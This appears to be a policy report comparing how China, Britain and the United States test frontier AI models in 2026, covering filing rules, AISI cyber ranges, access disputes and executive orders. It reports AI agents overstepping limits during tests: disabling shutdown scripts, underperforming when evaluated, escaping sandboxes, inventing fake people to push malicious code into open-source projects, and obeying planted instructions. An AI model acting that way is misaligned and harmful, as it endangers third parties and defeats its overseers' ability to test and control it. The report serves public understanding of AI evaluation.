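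Services for foreign users fall outside the Measures too. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might launch abroad first while waiting for their filing at home. Foreigners would then be using the model before Chinese officials had finished testing it.

One argument for the Chinese priorities is that hundreds of millions of people may use a popular chatbot, and harmful falsehoods, discrimination and leaks of personal data are much more common than attacks with engineered pathogens. The government also has a political interest in controlling what chatbots say about it. Still, an office that already requires test accounts from every provider could add questions about weapons or hacking without a new law. Its main obstacles would be a lack of expertise and time, especially if the CAC still has trouble keeping up with filings.

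### The industry ministry's benchmark

On 13 July 2026 a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies and experts to help build a safety benchmark for AI models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The centre considers current frameworks inadequate and wants a standardised platform that helps companies comply with the rules.

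The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in GB/T 45654-2025. The centre, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, helped draft that standard, so the benchmark probably tests the same list of risks. It would improve on the standard in one respect, because it is to include automated stress tests and jailbreak attacks, whereas the standard relies on fixed banks of questions. The six dimensions do not include hacking ability, biological knowledge or resistance to human control. The ministry does not run the filing procedure, and the report mentions no plan to make the benchmark a condition of filing.

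### The September framework

The framework that TC260 published on 14 September 2026 puts much more weight on dangerous capabilities. The committee wrote it under the CAC's guidance with several research institutes and companies, according to the state news agency's announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It is the third version in three years.

The first two versions of TC260's framework already covered loss of control. The 2024 version stated that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, and the 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes behaviour that has already occurred. Models have changed or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working. They have detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately done worse, or hidden what they had done, to get a more favourable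 result. Some have broken out of isolated test environments into real systems, which is clearly a reference to cases like Hugging Face. The framework notes that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable. It also covers autonomous cyberattacks by agents, and warns that AI may speed up its own improvement beyond what people can predict or control.

This is a franker account of the problem than most governments have published, but it is only advice. 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview on a Hangzhou news site, quotes Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, who describes the framework as guidance that regulators can use as a yardstick. A regulator could hold a company to it informally, and Chinese companies have good reason to comply. However, the research firm SemiAnalysis concludes that the framework imposes no mandatory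 duties linked to a model's capability, according to The Indian Express.

The framework recommends grading risks by where a system is used, how many people use it and how intelligent it is, so a model's abilities do play some part. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, there are five grades, and the framework is meant to feed into national standards, then industry rules, and finally how companies grade their own systems. If so, the framework could eventually change what companies have to test, but it has not yet changed the filing test.

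The officials and experts who presented the framework described testing arrangements close to the present ones. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report on China National Radio's website, includes an interview with Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the institutes that worked on the framework. He said it combined companies' self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators, with tests that change as the technology does. He did not say which abilities the regulators would check. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre said that routine professional testing was still urgently needed for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. These are easier to test than a model's ability to deceive its evaluators, so a state programme for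 testing deception or loss of control is probably some way off.

Binding tests are most likely to appear for AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC and two other bodies issued guidelines that name "operational loss of control" as a risk and require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, expects it to be the first of its kind in the world, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The standard could require every agent to pass a containment test before launch, which the filing offices could then repeat, but it was still being drafted in September.

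The security services might be secretly testing models for hacking ability. The minister for state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that month that American models such as Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, so his ministry is clearly interested in the subject. Any such tests would be hidden from the public, like the NSA's, and could hardly reassure anyone abroad.

### Published results for 31 models out of 857

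The filing procedure leaves almost no public evidence about safety. The CAC publishes the names of the services it has accepted but not their scores, and companies do not have to publish their assessments. The best available measure of what they publish voluntarily is a count by SemiAnalysis, reported by The Indian Express. It covers 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

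The researchers found a published safety result that they could match to the specific model for 31 of these releases, or 3.6%. Only nine had one at or before launch. They found no safety disclosure for 813. They counted results on harmful output, jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, but not companies' general claims to have trained a model to be safe. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control.

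The count covers only published tests, and the companies may have run many more in private. They must have run some, since every company that filed a chatbot had to submit an assessment. No comparable figure exists for American companies. Leading US developers publish system cards for some major launches, but a count that included every small or older model would probably make their record look worse too. The absence of any published set of dangerous-capability tests for a major model is more telling, because a developer with reassuring results would have had a good reason to publish them in 2026. Some developers may never have run these tests, which Chinese law does not require.

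Outsiders can fill part of the gap, because anyone can test an open-weight model without asking the developer. British and American government testers have examined Chinese models this way for dangers that no Chinese official has publicly tested them for. Chinese companies have started to do similar work. Fangcun AI, a private safety company, assessed DeepSeek's version 4.1 and found it much safer than earlier DeepSeek models and close to leading closed models in several areas. It also found that the model sometimes prioritized finishing a task over following restrictions on how to do it. In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said the problem was common to large models and not specific to DeepSeek.

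Fangcun sells safety services, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to such problems, and the Global Times is a state newspaper. But other researchers can download the same weights and check the finding. It concerns behaviour during a task, which the filing test does not measure.

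## Voluntary access in the United Kingdom: the AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangers that the Chinese filing test mostly leaves out, such as hacking skill, help with biological weapons and agents that go beyond their instructions. Unlike the Chinese regulators, it cannot keep a model off the market. It can test a closed model before release only if the developer agrees, and in September 2026 it became clear that the developer's government might have to agree as well.

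### Access by agreement

AISI receives models from the major developers before deployment under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Its staff of roughly 100 come from British intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports. AISI does not test every model, and in 2024 it said that it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art.

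AISI gets much more access than a customer does. Its *Incident Report* (2026) calls it a "trusted testing partner" that can switch off a developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI's testers could also read at least some of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, since their findings refer to it. This is generous black-box access on Charnock and colleagues' scale.

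Some companies have also let AISI examine their own controls, giving it a close view of their work before release that few outsiders get. In July 2026 AISI published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of frontier AI companies.

No statute requires developers to take part in AISI's testing. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give AISI statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a minister, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Under that approach, a medical regulator might examine a diagnostic tool, but a model still in the laboratory is not yet in use, so it has no obvious regulator.

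Members of the House of Lords were still asking for AI legislation in June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), and in October AISI still relied on voluntary agreements. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that on 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said the time had come to draw a clear line to keep humans in control of AI. A bill might follow, but the statement does not impose any duty on developers.

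### What the developer gets and what the public gets

The Star reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Gemini. AISI shares the problems it finds with the model's developer. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," a computer scientist at the institute told The Star. In February 2026 AISI published an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Skilled attackers therefore test developers' safeguards, and developers get a chance to fix weaknesses before criminals find them.

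AISI chooses what to publish about its tests. It publishes a good deal, including regular posts on individual models and, since December 2025, a *Frontier AI Trends Report* based on two years of tests. But the government does not say which models AISI has tested. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their newest models as Google had given to Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If AISI publishes nothing about a model, it may never have had access to the model, may have tested it and found little, or may have found something serious that it and the developer preferred to settle in private.

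On 7 September, Byrne, the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to AISI's director that a meeting requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026).

### The 32-step break-in

AISI tests models' hacking ability partly with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an agent has to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step intrusion into a company's network. The agent starts with access to the network and has a standard limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

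In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. An AISI update of 13 May put its success rate at six attempts in ten, up from three, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, a secondary source. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to complete it, in two attempts out of ten. By August, four publicly released closed models had done so, and the best two succeeded six and seven times in ten, according to a joint assessment by AISI and the American testing centre (NIST, 2026).

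A small gain in reliability on each step makes a large difference over a 32-step test. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that got each one right 93% of the time would finish about one run in ten (0.93^32 ≈ 0.1), while a model at 98.4% would finish about six in ten. Real agents can retry a failed step, so these figures are only illustrative, but the effect helps explain how models went from never finishing to usually finishing within months.

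Ten attempts per version are too few to measure such gains precisely. Of the two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested, one succeeded three times and the other six. If the versions were equally good, nine successes in 20 attempts would still be split at least that unevenly by chance more than a third of the time.

Anthropic had already publicised Mythos's hacking skill, but AISI added a comparison on equal terms by running the same tests on rival companies' models. Anthropic could hardly do this itself because it has no access to OpenAI's models with their filters off. On the hardest of AISI's shorter hacking tasks, Digital Watch reports average pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was thus roughly level with Mythos Preview, which readers could not have learned from Anthropic's announcement alone.

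UK ministers cited the finding almost immediately in an open letter to business leaders. They wrote that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. They added that AISI now estimated that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, down from its previous estimate of eight.

The range was a fairly easy target, though. NIST notes that The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, does not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contains a route that its designers planted. A success shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network when someone tells it to and gives it a way in.

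### When AISI's own agents got out of hand

While comparing an existing range with a new one in late July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. It turned filters off and gave the agents a live internet connection so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In ten of the runs, agents took unrequested actions against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's, about a fifth of its 43.

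In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI investigated and found that no real-world harm resulted, although it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

AISI had given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of anything. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that the task could not be solved within the rules. AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk of internet access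 with earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They relied on general monitoring because AISI had none specific to the evaluation. AISI told GitHub, where most of the behaviour took place, before publishing, and the story was public by 4 August. AISI responded much faster than OpenAI did with the Medicare portal. It is also auditing its past tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

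This problem is specific to state testing. A company whose agent attacks a stranger has made a mistake with its own product, but here a public body had borrowed a model and switched off the filters meant to prevent such attacks, and the model had then attacked members of the public. Developers might reasonably hesitate before lending such a model again, but they did not do so publicly. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that one of the two companies said it looked forward to working with AISI to learn more about the incident.

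In August, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of a test environment and onto the internet. The American firm Frontier Security ran the test independently (Insurance Journal, 2026), using sandbox software that AISI gives away, so AISI was much less involved than some headlines suggested. *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes Security Sandbox* attributes the escape to a basic network misconfiguration in the test environment. The model did not go on to attack other companies' websites. The incident shows that many people will use a government's free testing tools, and that AISI cannot make sure everyone sets them up correctly.

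AISI has since tightened network controls and begun adding monitors that can block an agent during a run. Testers must now justify internet access. Restricting access makes the tests safer but perhaps less informative, because a real attacker would be online. A hacking score from a sealed network is even more likely to understate what the model could do.

### Astra and the two rankings

AISI also based a test on the July incident. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, AISI placed the model in an environment with simulated software projects and developers and asked it to carry out a security test with a limited scope. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off. AISI wanted to see whether Astra would attack software outside that scope on its own initiative, much as Mythos 5 had done on the real internet.

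Astra completed a supply-chain attack, getting malicious code into software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes Astra creating fake identities to deceive developers and using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then reworded the instructions to limit the test explicitly to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

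If AISI ran Astra and Sol equally often, the smallest sample that gives both percentages is 48 runs each, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. Astra's true rate in this scenario could then plausibly lie between about 18% and 43%, and Sol's between 2% and 17%. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but it is fairly safe to say that Astra's is higher.

OpenAI's own test ranked Sol and Astra in the opposite order. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it exceeds its permitted scope. Without the safeguards that protect the public product, Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. Based on this and other evidence, OpenAI called Astra its best-aligned model.

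Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If Astra had a 29.2% chance of overstepping in each of OpenAI's cases, it would get through 20 in a row without doing so only about once in a thousand tries. The two tests probably put Astra in situations that it treated differently. One difference may be how the environment responded. Astra often asked AISI's simulation for permission before attacking, which the older models never did, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A model that asks first would look very well behaved in a test where the reply is "no", or where it stops and waits. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on situations close to those in its own evaluation, in which case the 0% would show that one known fault was gone.

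Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* shows that OpenAI's launch documents already disclosed an AISI finding about simulated supply-chain attacks. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI (2026) added a caveat to Astra's system card that seeing no failures does not establish reliability. OpenAI's own test of the same tendency had missed the problem AISI found, so a company reading only its own results would have concluded that the problem had gone away.

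The 29.2% figure does not predict how often customers will see this behaviour, because OpenAI's standard safeguards should block it. AISI says the main limitation of its test is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently. This could have lowered the figure, or raised it if the model was more willing to attack because it thought nobody was real. AISI concludes only that it is "possible the model could attempt this unsanctioned behaviour" outside a simulation. AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release.

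### The dispute over access

The US government used to help AISI get access to models. In April 2024 the two countries' testing institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. By the end of the year they had together tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

In 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg story in Business Standard. In the Lords debate on 16 June, a peer complained that Donald Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was waiting for Mythos at the time.

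The first known gap in AISI's access was Mythos 5.1, which the institute did not receive. Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee in September. According to The Indian Express, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1. De Zoete added that AISI still had pre-release access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested Astra before its release. In a passage quoted by Mint, he wrote that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps". Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given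 AISI no explanation. The two accounts are compatible if Anthropic told AISI who had the model but not why.

On 22 September Burnham met Trump at the United Nations in New York, during a trip he was using to promote AISI as a leader in AI safety. The same day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to let US agencies test new models before AISI, and that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. By ITPro's count, it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

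An American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy had still allowed AISI to test Astra before release only weeks earlier. Executive Order 14409 had created the US government's own voluntary tests in June. As described, the request placed AISI after the American testers but did not ban it from testing. A later turn is of little use, however, if the company releases the model first.

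On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters, according to its report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". This did not prove that the dispute was over, because the only model he named is Google's and the request Politico described had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic.

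The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he also credits a recent summit with King Charles III that brought ministers and technology executives together. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the government was meanwhile preparing to call for tougher security measures and international regulation.

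The dispute lasted 17 days, from Politico's report to The Telegraph's, during which ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything except Mythos 5.1. Outsiders learned about it from a leak, an official speaking to a reporter and a director's letter to a committee. The government had no legal right to access, so it regained it by asking. A country with less influence in Washington, or a worse relationship with it at the time, might have failed.

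### Zero Energy

Firm evidence has existed since October that AISI again has early access to OpenAI's newest models. On 1 December AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released publicly two weeks earlier. OpenAI says that AISI tested a pre-release version.

The test was a new cyber range, Zero Energy, which AISI had spent five months building. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no planted route. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. An agent starts without login credentials and must gain administrative control of the simulated company's research network.

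GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," de Zoete told The Guardian.

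AISI's report notes that the filters were off, no security team was watching the network, and one of Windows' main protections was disabled because it did not work well in the simulation. The range also had no cloud services, which most real companies use. A mistake in the network's configuration let the agents reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep from them at the start. This was the second setup error in five months. It harmed nobody because the network was sealed, and Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI kept the internet off throughout. But the error made the test easier than planned, so the fair conclusion is that these models can take over a hardened network once they can reach its internal systems.

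The findings went to the Prime Minister before publication, and on the same day the NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the agency also warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. A developer that publishes a hacking score has no cybersecurity agency to turn it into advice for hospitals and banks.

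### Trust against compulsion

Supporters of the British approach can point out that, without a legal order, AISI has had access to unreleased models with their filters off, seen the models' reasoning and been allowed to attack companies' internal monitors. The EU's AI Office can demand the same access but had not publicly used that power by early December. Chinese officials can insist on a test account, but the chatbot they test still has its refusal training. A developer that shows AISI a weakness faces no fine for it and gets help fixing it. Under compulsion, the same developer would probably hand over what the order specified and have its lawyers contest the rest.

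The record so far suggests that AISI can keep its access without softening its findings, despite the obvious worry that it could not. Between August and September it published embarrassing findings about both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's Astra, and OpenAI still gave it GPT-6.2 Astra before release. When AISI did lose access, the cause seems to have been the American government's wishes rather than a company's resentment. This evidence covers only a few months and two developers, both of which had good reasons to look cooperative after their own incidents that summer.

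Critics reply that voluntary access, however deep, cannot assure the public because developers can withdraw it. A developer that knows its model is troublesome has the most reason to keep it from AISI, and nothing stops it from doing so. The public might not notice, because the government refuses to say which models AISI has tested. The government and the developers have learned a great deal from voluntary testing about the models that AISI received, but the critics are right that it cannot support the claim that the frontier models on sale in Britain have passed an independent test.

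A power to compel access would close part of that gap. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a frontier model in the UK, and companies would have to accept AISI testing or stay out of the British market. Some might delay their British launch, and a US export order would still stop a willing company from complying. Such a law would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering it to anyone in Britain. The UK has no major AI developer of its own, and Parliament could not require testing of a model that exists only on American servers for American customers.

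A narrower law could require a developer selling a model in the UK to state whether AISI had tested it, which version AISI received and how long AISI had access. Developers would not have to hand over their models, so the law should do little damage to the relationships AISI depends on. It would also end the uncertainty about what it means when AISI publishes nothing about a model.

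## Voluntary access in the United States: Commerce Department and NSA testing

The US government, like the British, tests closed models only with their developers' consent, but it has two testers. A small centre in the Commerce Department has tested models since 2024, much as AISI does, and published some of its findings until June 2026. That month an executive order gave the NSA, whose tests are classified, the lead role in judging how well models can hack.

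### From safety institute to CAISSI

The centre began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. It also planned to work with AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies, according to a release quoted on longform.social.

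In 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes this as a pivot away from "safety". CAISI became the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. Its agreements were also meant to keep the government informed about "the state of international AI competition", which gave CAISI a stake in how American models compare with foreign ones.

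On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails.

The agreements let CAISI test a model before release, continue testing it afterwards and do other research with the developer. CAISI wrote that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, so its testers can measure abilities that are blocked in the public version. Experts from other agencies can take part through a task force called TRAINS, and some tests can run on classified systems, so a weapons scientist could test a model on material that private evaluators may not see.

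The announcement mentions no minimum testing time, no duty to publish and no consequence if a model does badly. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) similarly criticizes the 2024 agreements for not providing for public transparency and not including every frontier developer. The May announcement brought the number of companies to five, still without Meta. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements, but had published reports on only a few.

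The centre's present name follows from Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, the "super intelligence" order described in STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Reuters was calling it CAISSI within two weeks. There is no sign that the centre's duties changed with its name.

### Testing DeepSeek without asking

One of the reports that CAISI did publish concerned the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST announced the results on 30 September 2025 under the title *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. Its main findings were:

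- The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The gap was smaller in other fields.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks.
- Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times likelier than agents running on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. In the simulation, these agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.
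- With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The hijacking result matters most to ordinary users, because they would be the victims. The jailbreak result is less informative about determined criminals, since anyone with a model's weights can train it to stop refusing. Filters may also explain part of the gap between 94% and 8%. Three of the four American models are closed, and if CAISI reached them through the companies' normal interfaces, the companies' filters would have blocked some requests. DeepSeek's weights come without such filters.

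The US political test is almost the reverse of China's filing test. An answer about Taiwan that satisfied the CAC could count against the model in US testing.

Lutnick presented the report as proof that American AI dominates, as one would expect from a department that promotes American industry. But DeepSeek's models and some of the benchmarks are public, so anyone who doubts the results can repeat part of the work. Outsiders cannot do this for CAISI's tests of unreleased American models.

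DeepSeek published its weights, which gave every government white-box access. Testers can take as long as they like and know exactly which model they are testing, and the company cannot withdraw the model if it dislikes their report.

This access comes too late to affect the release, however, because anyone may already have a copy and nobody can recall them all. Testing the weights also doesn't show what users of DeepSeek's own app encounter, since the company may add filters or run a different version. The weights contain no record of DeepSeek's internal tests or of how its staff use stronger, unpublished models. Even with full access, testers could miss a backdoor if they didn't know what to look for.

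### Section 3 of the order, step by step

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a way to test closed American models for hacking ability. They had to consult several other offices, including the Commerce Department through NIST.

The agencies first had to create a classified process for measuring "advanced cyber capabilities". They may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see its own result.

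The next step is to set a threshold, and a model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model". The order gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. NIST helps to design the process but is not on this list. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director decides only where the threshold lies or also which models reach it. The Federation of American Scientists assumes the director decides both, which seems the more natural reading because the order does not give the second decision to anyone else.

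The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. But the government needs evidence of a model's hacking ability to decide whether the model is covered, so it would have to test the model before the 30 days begin or rely on the developer's own scores.

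The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still be taking part. A full 30 days would be slightly longer than the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. The days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If a company wanted to give a hacking model to some banks on 1 March so that they could fix their weaknesses, government testers could start on 30 January, and the public might not get the model until April.

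The government and the developer then choose the trusted partners together. The order sets no criteria for this choice, although early access to a model that is good at hacking could be valuable to any company that gets it.

The White House order states that nothing in Section 3 shall "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause applies only to Section 3 and leaves officials' other powers unchanged. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A company deciding whether to volunteer would take this into account, because taking part could help it avoid a sudden ban or could give officials the evidence for one.

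Section 3 does not specify what happens after a bad test result. The developer has no duty to fix the problem or delay the model's release, so officials would have to persuade it or use another law. The section also covers only hacking, so the order would not require anyone to check whether a covered model could help someone make a biological weapon or tends to deceive its users.

The Congressional Research Service also warns that developers may decline to take part, and that the criteria may be too narrow or the review too short. It adds that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would make those systems a target for spies and thieves. The service notes that Congress could make testing compulsory, and that one 2025 bill proposes evaluating certain models before deployment.

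### Why the centre stopped publishing

CAISI stopped publishing model assessments in June but continued to test models internally. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article from the week after Trump signed the order, republished by the Hindustan Times, reports that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing the assessments while the government implemented the order. Some news reports date the halt to August, which is when Congress began asking about it, according to the Associated Press.

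The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI still had not resumed. CAISI could have done so in August if the government had only wanted a pause while it built the new process. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

According to the Journal's sources, some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over model evaluation. Others were annoyed because they thought the order gave CAISI's existing work to a new group. The White House had also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements, though copies survive on other sites. The announcement revealed nothing secret about any model, so security concerns do not explain its removal well. Still, the sources are anonymous and some were on the losing side of the dispute, so this explanation for the halt is plausible but not established.

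The halt seems to have applied mainly to CAISI's own reports on particular models. The centre's joint assessment with AISI includes results up to August, and in October the centre helped to publish the guidance on control incidents.

OpenAI lobbied for CAISI, calling in June for it to have more money and responsibility, and OpenAI executive Chris Lehane praised the unit's sophisticated testing. The company may have wanted a capable government tester to survive, or it may have preferred a tester it already knew to an intelligence agency. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and White House adviser, worried that too much testing by anyone could slow deployment.

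### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official announced that the voluntary framework was complete and had met its deadline. Almost everything else known about it comes from unnamed sources. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the benchmark and threshold are classified but the framework itself is not. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the government had nevertheless decided to give the details only to participating companies.

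Officials met companies at the White House on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among those who attended, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Reports disagree about whether the companies had already seen the framework. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these three and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both could be right if the draft was incomplete or changed later.

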